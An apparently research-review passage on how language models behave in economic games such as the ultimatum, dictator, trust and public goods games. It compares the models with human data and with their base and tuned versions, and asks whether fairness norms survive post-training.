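Llama 3.3's mean offer looks human, but it averages very different offers. With $10 and an AI opponent, the model gave away an estimated 92 percent when it played for itself, but advised a person to give away only 20 percent. These estimates assume that changing the model's role has the same effect at every stake and against every opponent. The table shows the offers implied by a more detailed regression in the same study, which drops that assumption. It lists the offer for $10 and then for $10,000, with estimates below 0 or above 100 percent set to those limits.

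| Model plays for | Responder | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | AI | 54% → 6% | 50% → 5% | 92% → 100% |
| Itself | Person | 50% → 50% | 11% → 29% | 100% → 32% |
| A person | AI | 10% → 10% | 0% → 86% | 7% → 0% |
| A person | Person | 49% → 46% | 0% → 7% | 1% → 34% |

DeepSeek's offers seem to follow a norm that depends on whether the recipient is a person or an AI. It offered people about half at every stake, whether it played for itself or acted as an adviser, and usually offered AIs much less. Gemma's offers are harder to explain by any principle. As the sum grew, its offers to another AI fell steeply when it played for itself but rose steeply when it advised a person.

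Even DeepSeek's behavior is not consistent across roles. It advised people to offer other AIs about 10 percent. But when it was an AI responding to a person, its minimum acceptable offer was 27 percent of $10 and 13 percent of $10,000, according to the corresponding regression for responders. It would therefore have rejected the offers it recommended. Llama 3.2's minimum also varied with the players. It was usually at least half, but very low when the model played for itself against another AI.

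Fairness appears often in the models' stated reasons, but mostly as a way to avoid refusal. Many models still referred to fairness after their offers had moved away from an equal split. In one answer, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9, to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig's revised abstract describes such offers as a response to the risk of refusal. That would make the offers more cautious than generous, although an equal split should already be safe against most responders. The researchers warn against taking the stated reasons at face value.

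*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), a replication with five consumer assistants, found much less variation. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini all offered between 30 and 47 percent. Offers still rose by 4 to 25 percentage points when the responder was a person, and the smallest acceptable share rose by 11 to 26 points when the assistant acted for a person. All five accepted smaller shares as the sum grew.

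Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF made some models excessively generous, while Gu suggests that repeated rounds of it brought offers closer to human norms and led models to behave as if they were human. If RLHF can explain offers of both 92 percent and 40 percent, it does not predict what a model will offer. Neither study tested a base model, so neither shows what RLHF changed. The models also differ in other ways, including size and developer.

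### Offers that follow the instructions

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models with villagers in northeast India. The human data come from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which the sum ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. The villagers offered 19 percent on average. The models' averages ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45 percent for GPT-5.1. (The study's labels GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 don't match the identifiers it lists, which belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

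Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. Opus offered 23 percent of 20 rupees, 37 percent of 200 and 8 percent of 2,000. Kimi K1.5's offers went from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, up to 19 percent, and back to 0.5 percent at 20,000 rupees. Neither a dislike of inequality nor a desire for money easily explains these jumps.

Five of the ten models also gave away more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave away nearly half when the recipient had no veto, but offered only 17 to 32 percent when the responder could refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand the threat of refusal. But the instructions for the two games also differed. Both advised the proposer to offer as little as possible, and the ultimatum instructions included a much longer argument for doing so, which explained why a responder should accept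 anything. The longer argument may be why the models offered less, which would support the view that they follow the prompt.

The effect of a small wording change also supports this view. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and one version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this request at the end. By the study's regression estimates, the repetition raised offers by 30 points for Kimi, 21 for Opus and 15 for GPT-4. It hardly affected GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by 7 points. With the request repeated, Sonnet offered 30 percent in all 1,500 trials.

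The repeated sentence adds nothing to the rules, but it changes the balance between the conflicting requests to act like a human and to offer the minimum. The conflict appears in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for a sum of 20 rupees, which alternated between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 before settling on 5. It included discussion of whether the user wanted the answer from game theory or a human one, and cited the usual results of human experiments. This reasoning looks more like searching for the expected answer than applying a norm.

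Prior wealth also affected models' offers more than people's. Telling GPT-4 and Kimi that they already had 493 rupees lowered their offers by about 15 points. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth on the villagers' offers.

### Neutral wording and system prompts

These instructions push models toward low offers, so they are a poor test of what a model does when the prompt is neutral. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and gave each to eight models ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message.

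Most models tended toward an equal split whatever the variation. When they departed from it, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen was more often selfish. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to half almost throughout, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

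The spelling of a currency has no bearing on fairness, so Gemini's change is good evidence against a stable norm in that model. But Claude and DeepSeek hardly changed under the same variations. The third view may therefore hold for some models but not others.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on most models, but the long ones that developers use in their products sometimes had a large one. DeepSeek's and Grok's system prompts both made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. Einwiller and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Llama and DeepSeek models changed much. This sensitivity to system prompts complicates comparisons between consumer assistants, because a user who adds no instructions may still be measuring the effect of the developer's hidden ones.

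Models commonly offer an equal split when the wording is neutral, while their offers vary widely when the instructions argue for the minimum. Many models may have a fair default that a few sentences of argument can override. But the two studies used different games and mostly different models, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

### From instructions to characters

A persona prompt tells the model who to be. John Horton's 2023 work with GPT-3 was the first widely known use of such prompts in economic games. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) updated it with newer models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They gave models dictator games that Charness and Rabin had designed for people. In one game, the dictator can take 600 units and leave the recipient 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A model told to care only about its own payoff chose selfishly, and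 one told to care about fairness chose the more equal outcome. Without instructions, some models maximized the total payoff, while others tended to be selfish.

Phelps and Russell report in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2024) that these prompts had no effect on the older versions of GPT-3 that Horton first tested. A persona can affect a model only if the model is capable enough to turn a description into a choice. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas. It followed them better in the dictator game, which requires only one decision, than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found only some evidence that the cooperative personas adjusted their cooperation to what the other player did.

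Assigning different personas to the same model can also lead it to state opposing standards of fairness. About 82 percent of people in a 1986 study called it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question while assigning it political identities from socialist to libertarian. GPT-4 always called the increase unfair or very unfair when given a left-leaning identity, but its answers were more tolerant when the identity was conservative or libertarian.

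### Selfish and unselfish players in the trust game

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, measured how much a persona changes a model's behavior in the trust game. They used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so the models are old. Each player started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the amount sent was tripled. The receiver could return points from both the tripled amount and their own 12.

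The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment. The researchers classed those who had given less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game as selfish, and those who had given at least 15 as unselfish. The table shows the average shares in single-round games.

| Player | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, selfish | Returned, default | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
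| People | 49% | 66% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 23% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 27% | 37% |

Without a persona, the models sent about half, as people did. Adding a persona changed the models' behavior 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching models did. Selfish and unselfish people returned nearly the same share, but ChatGPT-4 returned seven times as much with an unselfish persona as with a selfish one. The models seem to have acted out the meaning of the word "selfish" more than the behavior of somewhat selfish people.

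The models still differed under the same persona. With a selfish persona, Bard sent half of its points and Claude sent a fifth. Claude was also inconsistent under that persona, sending 20 percent in the single-round game, 66 percent in the opening round of a six-round game, and 18 percent when a die roll could end the longer game early.

A model's default could still affect its behavior under a persona. Suppose that an instruction to be selfish divides a model's odds of making a fair offer by 16. A model that was fair 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 4, or 20 percent. A model that was fair half the time drops to about 6 percent. Both look selfish, but the model with the fairer default is still fairer. If defaults persist like this, and an instruction affects each model similarly, models should keep the same fairness ranking when given the same persona.

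In the trust game, the models' default ranking held only partly when they were told to be selfish or unselfish. Claude returned the least both by default and when told to be selfish, and ChatGPT-4 returned the most both by default and when told to be unselfish. But Claude sent slightly more than the others by default, the least when told to be selfish, and the most when told to be unselfish. The instruction evidently affected Claude more strongly than the others. Three models are too few to settle the question, but the same comparison with more models would be informative.

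The models reacted much less to the other player than to the persona. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised the amount they sent in the next round by about 14 points. In the standard repeated game, ChatGPT-4 and Bard showed no such response by default, and Claude sent slightly less. The method may partly explain this apparent lack of reciprocity. Ou and colleagues had each model play both sides of several games in one query, so the model may have been writing out a plausible series of moves.

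### Characters in bargaining games

More detailed personas change how models play as responders more than how they play as proposers. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) built 1,000 personas from a survey that measured 21 traits in real Americans, including trust, altruism and the dislike of having less than others. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then played the ultimatum game for 100 coins.

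Without personas, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly offered about 40 coins, and Claude's most common offer was 50. Personas moved GPT-4o's and Gemini's most common offers to 50 and spread Claude's offers over a range below 50. As responders without personas, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With personas, they refused more of the unfair offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The study's measure of distance from the human data fell by 58 to 69 percent for responders under the better of two sets of traits, but only by 14 to 33 percent for proposers.

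Part of this improvement comes from the design. The researchers used the least random setting and gave every proposer without a persona the same prompt, so those offers could hardly vary. Almost any 1,000 different prompts would have made the offers more varied. A persona that states how much someone dislikes having less also comes close to telling the responder when to refuse. Kitadai and colleagues matched a population rather than particular people, because the survey and the game had different participants. Their result is therefore compatible with Binz and colleagues' finding that describing an individual hardly helps a model predict that individual's choices.

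Some personas produce less extreme behavior than their names suggest. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,700 games in which six models played greedy, fair or selfless characters. The players had $10 to divide and up to five rounds to agree. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labeled greedy in 896 of 899 opening moves, but settled for 60 to 64 percent on average. The average human proposer tries to keep about 60 percent without being told to be greedy.

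Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperation keeps the models from demanding more, but acknowledge that they did not compare them with base models. Bargaining could also be a cause, because a greedy player who expects refusals has a reason to ask for less. The final split also depends on the responder, but refusals are not the whole explanation, because the models' opening demands also averaged less than 70 percent. A dictator game with a greedy player would be a better test, since nobody can refuse the dictator's offer.

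Cooperation also persisted in "split or steal", a version of the prisoner's dilemma with conversation. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 Portuguese characters, from a forgiving student to a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Each played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. If both players split, they got 3 points each. If both stole, they got 1 each. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

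Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds, and this was the most common outcome for every group of characters. Self-interested and analytical characters exploited the partner more often than generous or dutiful ones did. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied more. Leon and colleagues caution that these defaults make the effect of a persona hard to isolate, and that the partner's own cooperation may have contributed. Selfish personas also had good reason to cooperate, because they can profit from keeping a cooperative partner for 15 rounds.

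### Conditional norms in people

Those who think models hold stable norms can reply that people also respond to stakes and framing. The villagers in Andersen and colleagues' experiment offered an average of 24 percent when dividing 20 rupees, but 12 percent when dividing 20,000. They also offered less than half of the 40 percent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across many experiments. Andersen and colleagues had worded their instructions to elicit low offers, and the villagers may have differed from other participants in other ways. Still, few people would conclude from the low offers that the villagers had no sense of fairness.

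It may also be reasonable for a model to treat its own money and a client's differently. Someone who would give most of a windfall to a stranger should not necessarily advise a client to do the same. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people apply different norms to machines that decide how to split resources, but do not object to machines enforcing norms. Llama 3.3's widely different offers for itself and for a person could therefore reflect its different roles, although giving away 92 percent is still unusual by human standards.

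The evidence on opponents is less favorable to this reply. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. But participants were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person. Araujo and Uhlig didn't specify in their prompts who, if anyone, would benefit from an AI's share. DeepSeek's low offers to AIs might therefore rest on the assumption that nobody would. Researchers could check this by naming a human beneficiary in the prompt.

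Most of the models also change their offers predictably. In Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, the stake and the types of player explain 94 percent of the variance in DeepSeek's offers, 89 percent in Gemma's and about 85 percent in each Llama's, but only 29 percent in GPT-5 mini's and 14 percent in Mistral's. This predictability doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that simply followed every cue in its prompt would be predictable too. Gemma's offers are almost as predictable as DeepSeek's, yet they follow no recognizable rule of fairness.

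A norm should predict behavior in situations that researchers did not use to infer it. If DeepSeek's rule is to offer people half, it should also offer half when the sum is outside the tested range and when the parties are dividing chores or credit instead of money.

### Obedience and defaults

A model that acts selfishly when instructed to may still be fair by default. People can play a ruthless landlord in a board game and still split the bill evenly afterwards. The first view, that norms survive post-training, even predicts that a model can play both selfish and generous characters, because it learned both from text.

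Still, a default that lasts only until someone writes a different instruction may have little practical importance. An assistant that splits $10 evenly by default but adopts any greedy character on request does not protect the person on the other side of the bargain. That person's protection depends on how much pressure the default withstands, which researchers could measure by gradually strengthening an instruction from a mild suggestion to a direct order and recording when the offers change.

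Post-training may itself make models sensitive to the prompt, because instruction tuning teaches them to do what the user asks. If tuning made a model more obedient but left its default offers unchanged, a test with a greedy persona would wrongly suggest that its fairness norm had weakened. Comparisons of training stages therefore need to include several neutral prompts as well as any personas.

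## Cooperation and reciprocity before and after each training stage

The three views lead to different predictions about how a base model and its tuned versions will play the same game. If norms learned from text survive, all the versions should share and retaliate in roughly the same way. If post-training replaces those norms with approved behavior, the tuned versions should cooperate more and forgive more readily. If models hold no stable norm, the way a prompt presents the game should matter about as much as the training stage. Studies of how well models predict human moves can't determine which view is right.

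### The memory curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. They prompted the players to aim for the highest long-run total and told them there was a 99 percent chance of another round, so the players had good reason to keep cooperating.

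A little history increased cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B contributed in 3 percent of public goods rounds with no visible history, and in every round when the previous one was visible. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew, which the researchers call the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds with two past rounds visible, 36 percent with five and 21 percent with 80. The other ten combinations stayed above 90 percent cooperation with two or more visible rounds. The effect also depended on the game. With any visible history, GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust game its cooperation fell from 93 percent with two visible rounds to 7 percent with 80.

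The proposed explanation is that a longer record keeps past retaliation visible. One player defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. Both moves soon drop out of the prompt if players see only the last two rounds, so cooperation can restart. With an 80-round record, the moves remain and lead to further defection, which adds to the record. If each of two players defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds, the chance that at least one accident is visible is 4 percent with a two-round record and 80 percent with an 80-round one.

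The researchers tested whether the content of the record matters, and not just its length, by keeping 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replacing the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. This rules out a general difficulty with long prompts as the cause of the drop, but it doesn't show that the models were retaliating, because a model that just continues the pattern in its prompt would also cooperate more.

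Some of the models' written reasoning looks more like pattern-following. By the last round of one game with 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning had shrunk to a note of the previous round's moves and payoffs. Across the models, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer with longer histories, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. A growing grudge should have made words like "betray" more common.

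### Seven lineages at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, examines at which training stage the curse appears. It covers seven lineages of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each lineage has a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained further, using preference tuning in six lineages and another kind of reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath.

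Each of the 21 models played copies of itself for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last two rounds or at most the last 40. The models wrote a short rationale before choosing. Besides versions of the public goods and trust games, the study used five others:

- In the Donation prisoner's dilemma, each of three players can pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the other two.
- In the Volunteer's dilemma, all three players receive a benefit if at least one of them volunteers, but every volunteer pays a cost.
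- In Assurance, each player can take a safe 3 points or join a project that pays slightly more if enough players join and nothing otherwise.
- In the common-pool game, players take a little or a lot from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less as the total taken rises.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, adjusted by a bonus for the lower claimant and an equal penalty for the higher.

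The first four of these, like the public goods and trust games, offer two choices, one of which counts as cooperative. Averaged over these six games, extending the visible history from two to 40 rounds lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in instruction-tuned models and 10.9 after further training. Both tuned versions cooperated less with the longer history in all seven lineages, whereas five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more. InternLM2 was the exception to the overall pattern, as cooperation fell by 7.6 points in its base version and by less than 3 in its tuned versions.

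About 70 percent of the extra decline was already present after instruction tuning. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that models acquired their political opinions mostly at that stage. The estimates are rough because they come from only seven lineages. The 95 percent interval for the extra decline after instruction tuning is about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and the later training could have had no additional effect.

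The tuned models also cooperated less overall. With 40 visible rounds, they cooperated less on average than the base models in every two-choice game. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in two of these games. Payoffs become less favorable to cooperation from left to right.

| Game and stage | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Donation: total benefit to others per point of cost** | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
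| Base | 54.3 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| After further training | 11.7 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| **Volunteer: cost as a share of the benefit** | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Base | 80.6 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 51.9 | 49.3 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| After further training | 46.0 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 33.8 |

In the Donation game, less cooperation always lowers the group's total payoff. In the Volunteer's dilemma it may not, because one volunteer is enough and any others bear the cost without adding any benefit. If three players volunteer independently at the base models' rate in the last column, 70.2 percent, each earns 0.36 of the benefit on average after costs. At the instruction-tuned models' 42.3 percent, each earns 0.44. When volunteering costs little, however, the base models' higher rate is better for everyone. The move labeled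 "cooperation" in these results is therefore not always the one a considerate person would choose.

### One decision or many

Training after instruction tuning seems to affect single decisions and repeated play differently. CoopShift also tested each model on single decisions, with no history and no mention of future rounds. The table gives differences in percentage points, where a positive number means that the version with further training cooperated more than the instruction-tuned one.

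| Game | One decision | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common pool | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

All seven lineages moved in the same direction only in the Volunteer's dilemma, and they differ so much that most of the individual averages could be due to chance. Still, preference tuning could look beneficial in a single-decision test of a game where it makes no difference, or does harm, once the players respond to each other. Dictator games and most ultimatum games with models are single-decision tests.

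In Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, a lineage with seven released stages, cooperation fell and then recovered, which a test of only the first and last stages would have missed. With 40 rounds of history visible, the model cooperated 54 percent of the time as a base model, 46 percent after instruction tuning and 39 percent after RLHF. Cooperation rose to 56 percent after another round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded following explicit constraints on the form of an answer. The final model cooperated as often as the base model, at 54 percent, but a longer visible history reduced its cooperation by 10.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the base model.

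### What a base model's cooperation means

These comparisons use the base model's choices as a baseline, but those choices may not reflect any tendency to cooperate. In the Donation game, base models cooperated about 54 percent of the time whether a gift did a lot of good or hardly any. A model choosing between two labels at random would produce a similar result. However, cooperation averaged about 87 percent in Assurance and 76 percent in the Volunteer's dilemma, so random choice can't be the whole explanation.

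The next table shows each base model separately, which is more informative than the average. It gives their cooperation with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the payoff settings. The last column shows the average claim in the traveler's dilemma, scaled from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 100 for the highest. High claims are cooperative because two players who both claim a lot both receive a lot.

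| Base model | Public goods | Donation | Volunteer | Assurance | Traveler's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 27 |
| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 42% | 36% | 41% | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% | 51% | 73% | 32 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10% | 2% | 57% | 96% | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16% | 1% | 91% | 100% | 58 |

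SmolLM2 appears highly cooperative in the two-choice games and highly uncooperative in the traveler's dilemma. A tendency to pick the first option could produce both results. In *The Memory Curse*, the cooperative move in the public goods and trust games had the first label, A0, while the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma had the last, A3. If CoopShift kept that arrangement, SmolLM2 may have chosen the first label almost every time, regardless of the payoffs. A weaker version of the same tendency could explain the results for DeepSeekMath and Llama.

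InternLM2 chose the cooperative option about 40 percent of the time in every game, and Mistral chose it about half the time in three of the four, which puts these two closest to indifference. OLMo and Qwen3 almost never cooperated in the Donation game, where keeping one's points always leaves a player with more in the current round, but nearly always did in Assurance, where joining is worthwhile if the others join. These two base models evidently distinguish between games, and they look more like calculating players than like people with a strong fairness norm.

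Much of the apparent loss of cooperation during instruction tuning comes from the three lineages whose base models nearly always cooperated. Without them, the average drop shrinks from 40 points to 7 in the Donation game and from 29 to 7 in the Volunteer's dilemma. In the public goods game, a drop of 20 points becomes a rise of 11. The effect of instruction tuning on how models respond to history depends less on these three lineages. In the other four, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 2.7 points in base models and 7.3 points in instruction-tuned models, although four lineages is a very small sample.

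CoopShift's sampling settings also make weak preferences look strong. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the tokens a model already favors, and then kept only the most likely tokens that together held 80 percent of the probability. If the software applied these steps in the usual order, a model that gave one label a 73 percent probability and the other 27 percent after writing its rationale would choose the first label every time. A model that cooperates 99 percent of the time may therefore have only a weak preference for cooperating.

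Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in Llama 3 8B. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with options called Cooperate and Defect, the base model put almost all its probability on cooperating, while the instruction-tuned version put only 39 percent on it. They suggest that the base model learned this tendency from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone. That explanation would support the view that models learn norms from text, but the drop after instruction tuning does not support the view that those norms survive fine-tuning.

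But the tendency may come from the word "Cooperate", which was also listed first among the options. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this on tuned models. Three larger models cooperated in about 90 to 100 percent of rounds when the options had their usual names, even if the prompt didn't name the game. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, with the same payoffs, cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, none of the three cooperated more than 39 percent of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't repeat the test on the base model, so its near-certain cooperation could be a response to the positive label.

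*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a standard set of six choices to measure how much weight models give to another person's payoff. The models' answers depended on whether they chose for themselves or predicted other people's preferences, and showed signs of bias from the order of the options. On average, the answers had no detectable relation to how the models then played a social dilemma.

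### A lost norm or a new response

If the base models had no clear norm of cooperation, tuning can't have removed one. Tuning may instead have taught the models to respond to payoffs and to other players, and some of CoopShift's results support this. When each contributed unit returned 0.4 to its contributor instead of 0.8, base models contributed about 3 points less, by the study's fitted trend, and both tuned versions contributed about 10 points less. In Assurance, base models did not respond to the size of the reward for success, while cooperation in the tuned versions fell by 8 and 12 points as the reward shrank.

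The new sensitivity does not extend to every game. In the Donation game, tuned models mostly kept their points regardless of how much good a gift would do. In the Volunteer's dilemma, base and instruction-tuned models responded about equally, on average, to the cost of volunteering, and OLMo became less sensitive to it after tuning. As the cost rose, the base version's volunteering rate fell from 83 to 30 percent, while the instruction-tuned version's fell only from 41 to 27 percent.

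CoopShift also gave the models identical invented histories and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. In the common-pool game, the prospect of another round increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in instruction-tuned models and 25 after further training. A player who cares about the future should respond this way. In the public goods game, however, the same instructions made little difference on average.

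The results of a further test are harder to explain by self-interest. The researchers told tuned models that they were in the last round of a public goods game, with or without showing them records from real games between models. A selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round in either case. The instruction-tuned models contributed 52 percent of the time without the records and 36 percent with them. For the versions with further training, the rates were 47 and 35 percent.

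A tuned model that withdraws cooperation after its partner defects resembles the conditional cooperators that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, people who give less when others give less. By that standard, it is closer to human reciprocity than a base model that cooperates regardless. Its withdrawal is also evidence against the replacement view, which predicts more forgiveness.

The remaining difficulty is distinguishing reciprocity from a model copying its own moves. CoopShift's invented histories include one in which only the other players cooperated and one in which only the model did. A model that reciprocates should cooperate more after the first, while one that copies itself should cooperate more after the second. The study's published results average over these histories, but comparing the two at each stage would show whether tuning taught the models to respond to others' behavior or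 repeat their own.

These findings may not hold for the largest models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the final round of repeated games. Google's newest models always defected when nobody could punish them, but otherwise cooperated throughout. Post-training evidently doesn't bring all models to the same level of cooperation, and we can't tell from seven lineages of small models whether a given developer's methods will raise or lower it.

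### The missing ultimatum test

The ultimatum game would be a better test of whether a fairness norm survives fine-tuning. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 loses money and, in a single game, gains no future benefit. A single game also has no earlier moves for the model to copy. A preference for one label would be easy to detect, because the model would accept $1 offers as often as $5 offers. No published study appears to have measured offers and rejections at every released stage of the same models.

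*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a suitable method. The researchers had models play the ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10 and repeated each setting 100 times. They defined a model's responder threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. They then used the threshold to estimate a, which measures the dislike of being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If the threshold is a share s of the sum, then a = s / (1 − 2s), so a threshold of 30 percent gives a = 0.75 and a threshold of 10 percent gives a = 0.125.

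Researchers could run this test on CoopShift's 21 models, which are all publicly available. They would need to present every offer from nothing to the whole sum, and to swap the order and names of "accept" and "reject". Recording the probability of each answer would avoid distortion from sampling. The same models should also make offers in the ultimatum and dictator games.

A threshold near 30 percent at all three stages would be strong evidence that the norm survives. If the threshold were 30 percent in the base model and close to zero after instruction tuning, post-training would have replaced the norm, which would likely explain GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 out of $100. A threshold that moved whenever the labels were swapped would support the view that models follow the prompt. If a base model's acceptance rate did not rise with the offer, the model would have no visible norm for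 tuning to preserve. Any threshold in the finished assistant would then have emerged during post-training, even if pretraining had made it easier to learn.

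## How training for reasoning and for reward changes giving and punishing

Reasoning training doesn't reward fairness, and neither does training a model directly on the points it earns in games. Either could therefore remove a norm that survived instruction tuning and preference tuning.

### Six games with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers in six games, with 100 trials per model and game. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them to a project that doubled them. Two games tested punishment directly by letting a model give up 6 points to take 30 from another player. In one game, that player was a partner who had received 50 points from the model and given nothing back. In the other, it was a stranger who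 had taken points from someone else.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods | Smallest acceptable offer | Punished as victim | Punished as onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 81% |
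| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% | higher | lower | higher |

Every reasoning version gave and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude with extended thinking still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods trials, while Gemini went from always contributing to almost never contributing.

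Gifts fell much less than cooperation did. o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of dictator games, but it seems to have split the money equally in most of the others, since its average and spread match giving exactly half in all of them. Gemini's thinking version and R1 gave 30 and 28 percent of the money. Reasoning made these two models less generous, which brought their giving close to that of people.

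Punishment didn't fall in every case. The smallest offer R1 would accept in the ultimatum game was more than twice V3's, and R1 always punished as an onlooker. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, these thresholds imply that R1's dislike of getting less than the other player is about 0.39, compared with 0.125 for V3. A player who cared only about points would accept almost any offer and never give up points to punish, so R1 hadn't simply become selfish.

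Some of the non-reasoning results may reflect a preference for the first option rather than a norm. The cooperative or punishing move was always Option A, listed first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in 396 of 400 trials. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* randomized the labels and their order, and the same model cooperated in only 13 percent of first rounds. The apparent collapse of its cooperation and punishment after reasoning training may therefore be largely because it stopped preferring the first option. Such a preference can't explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times when it was the victim.

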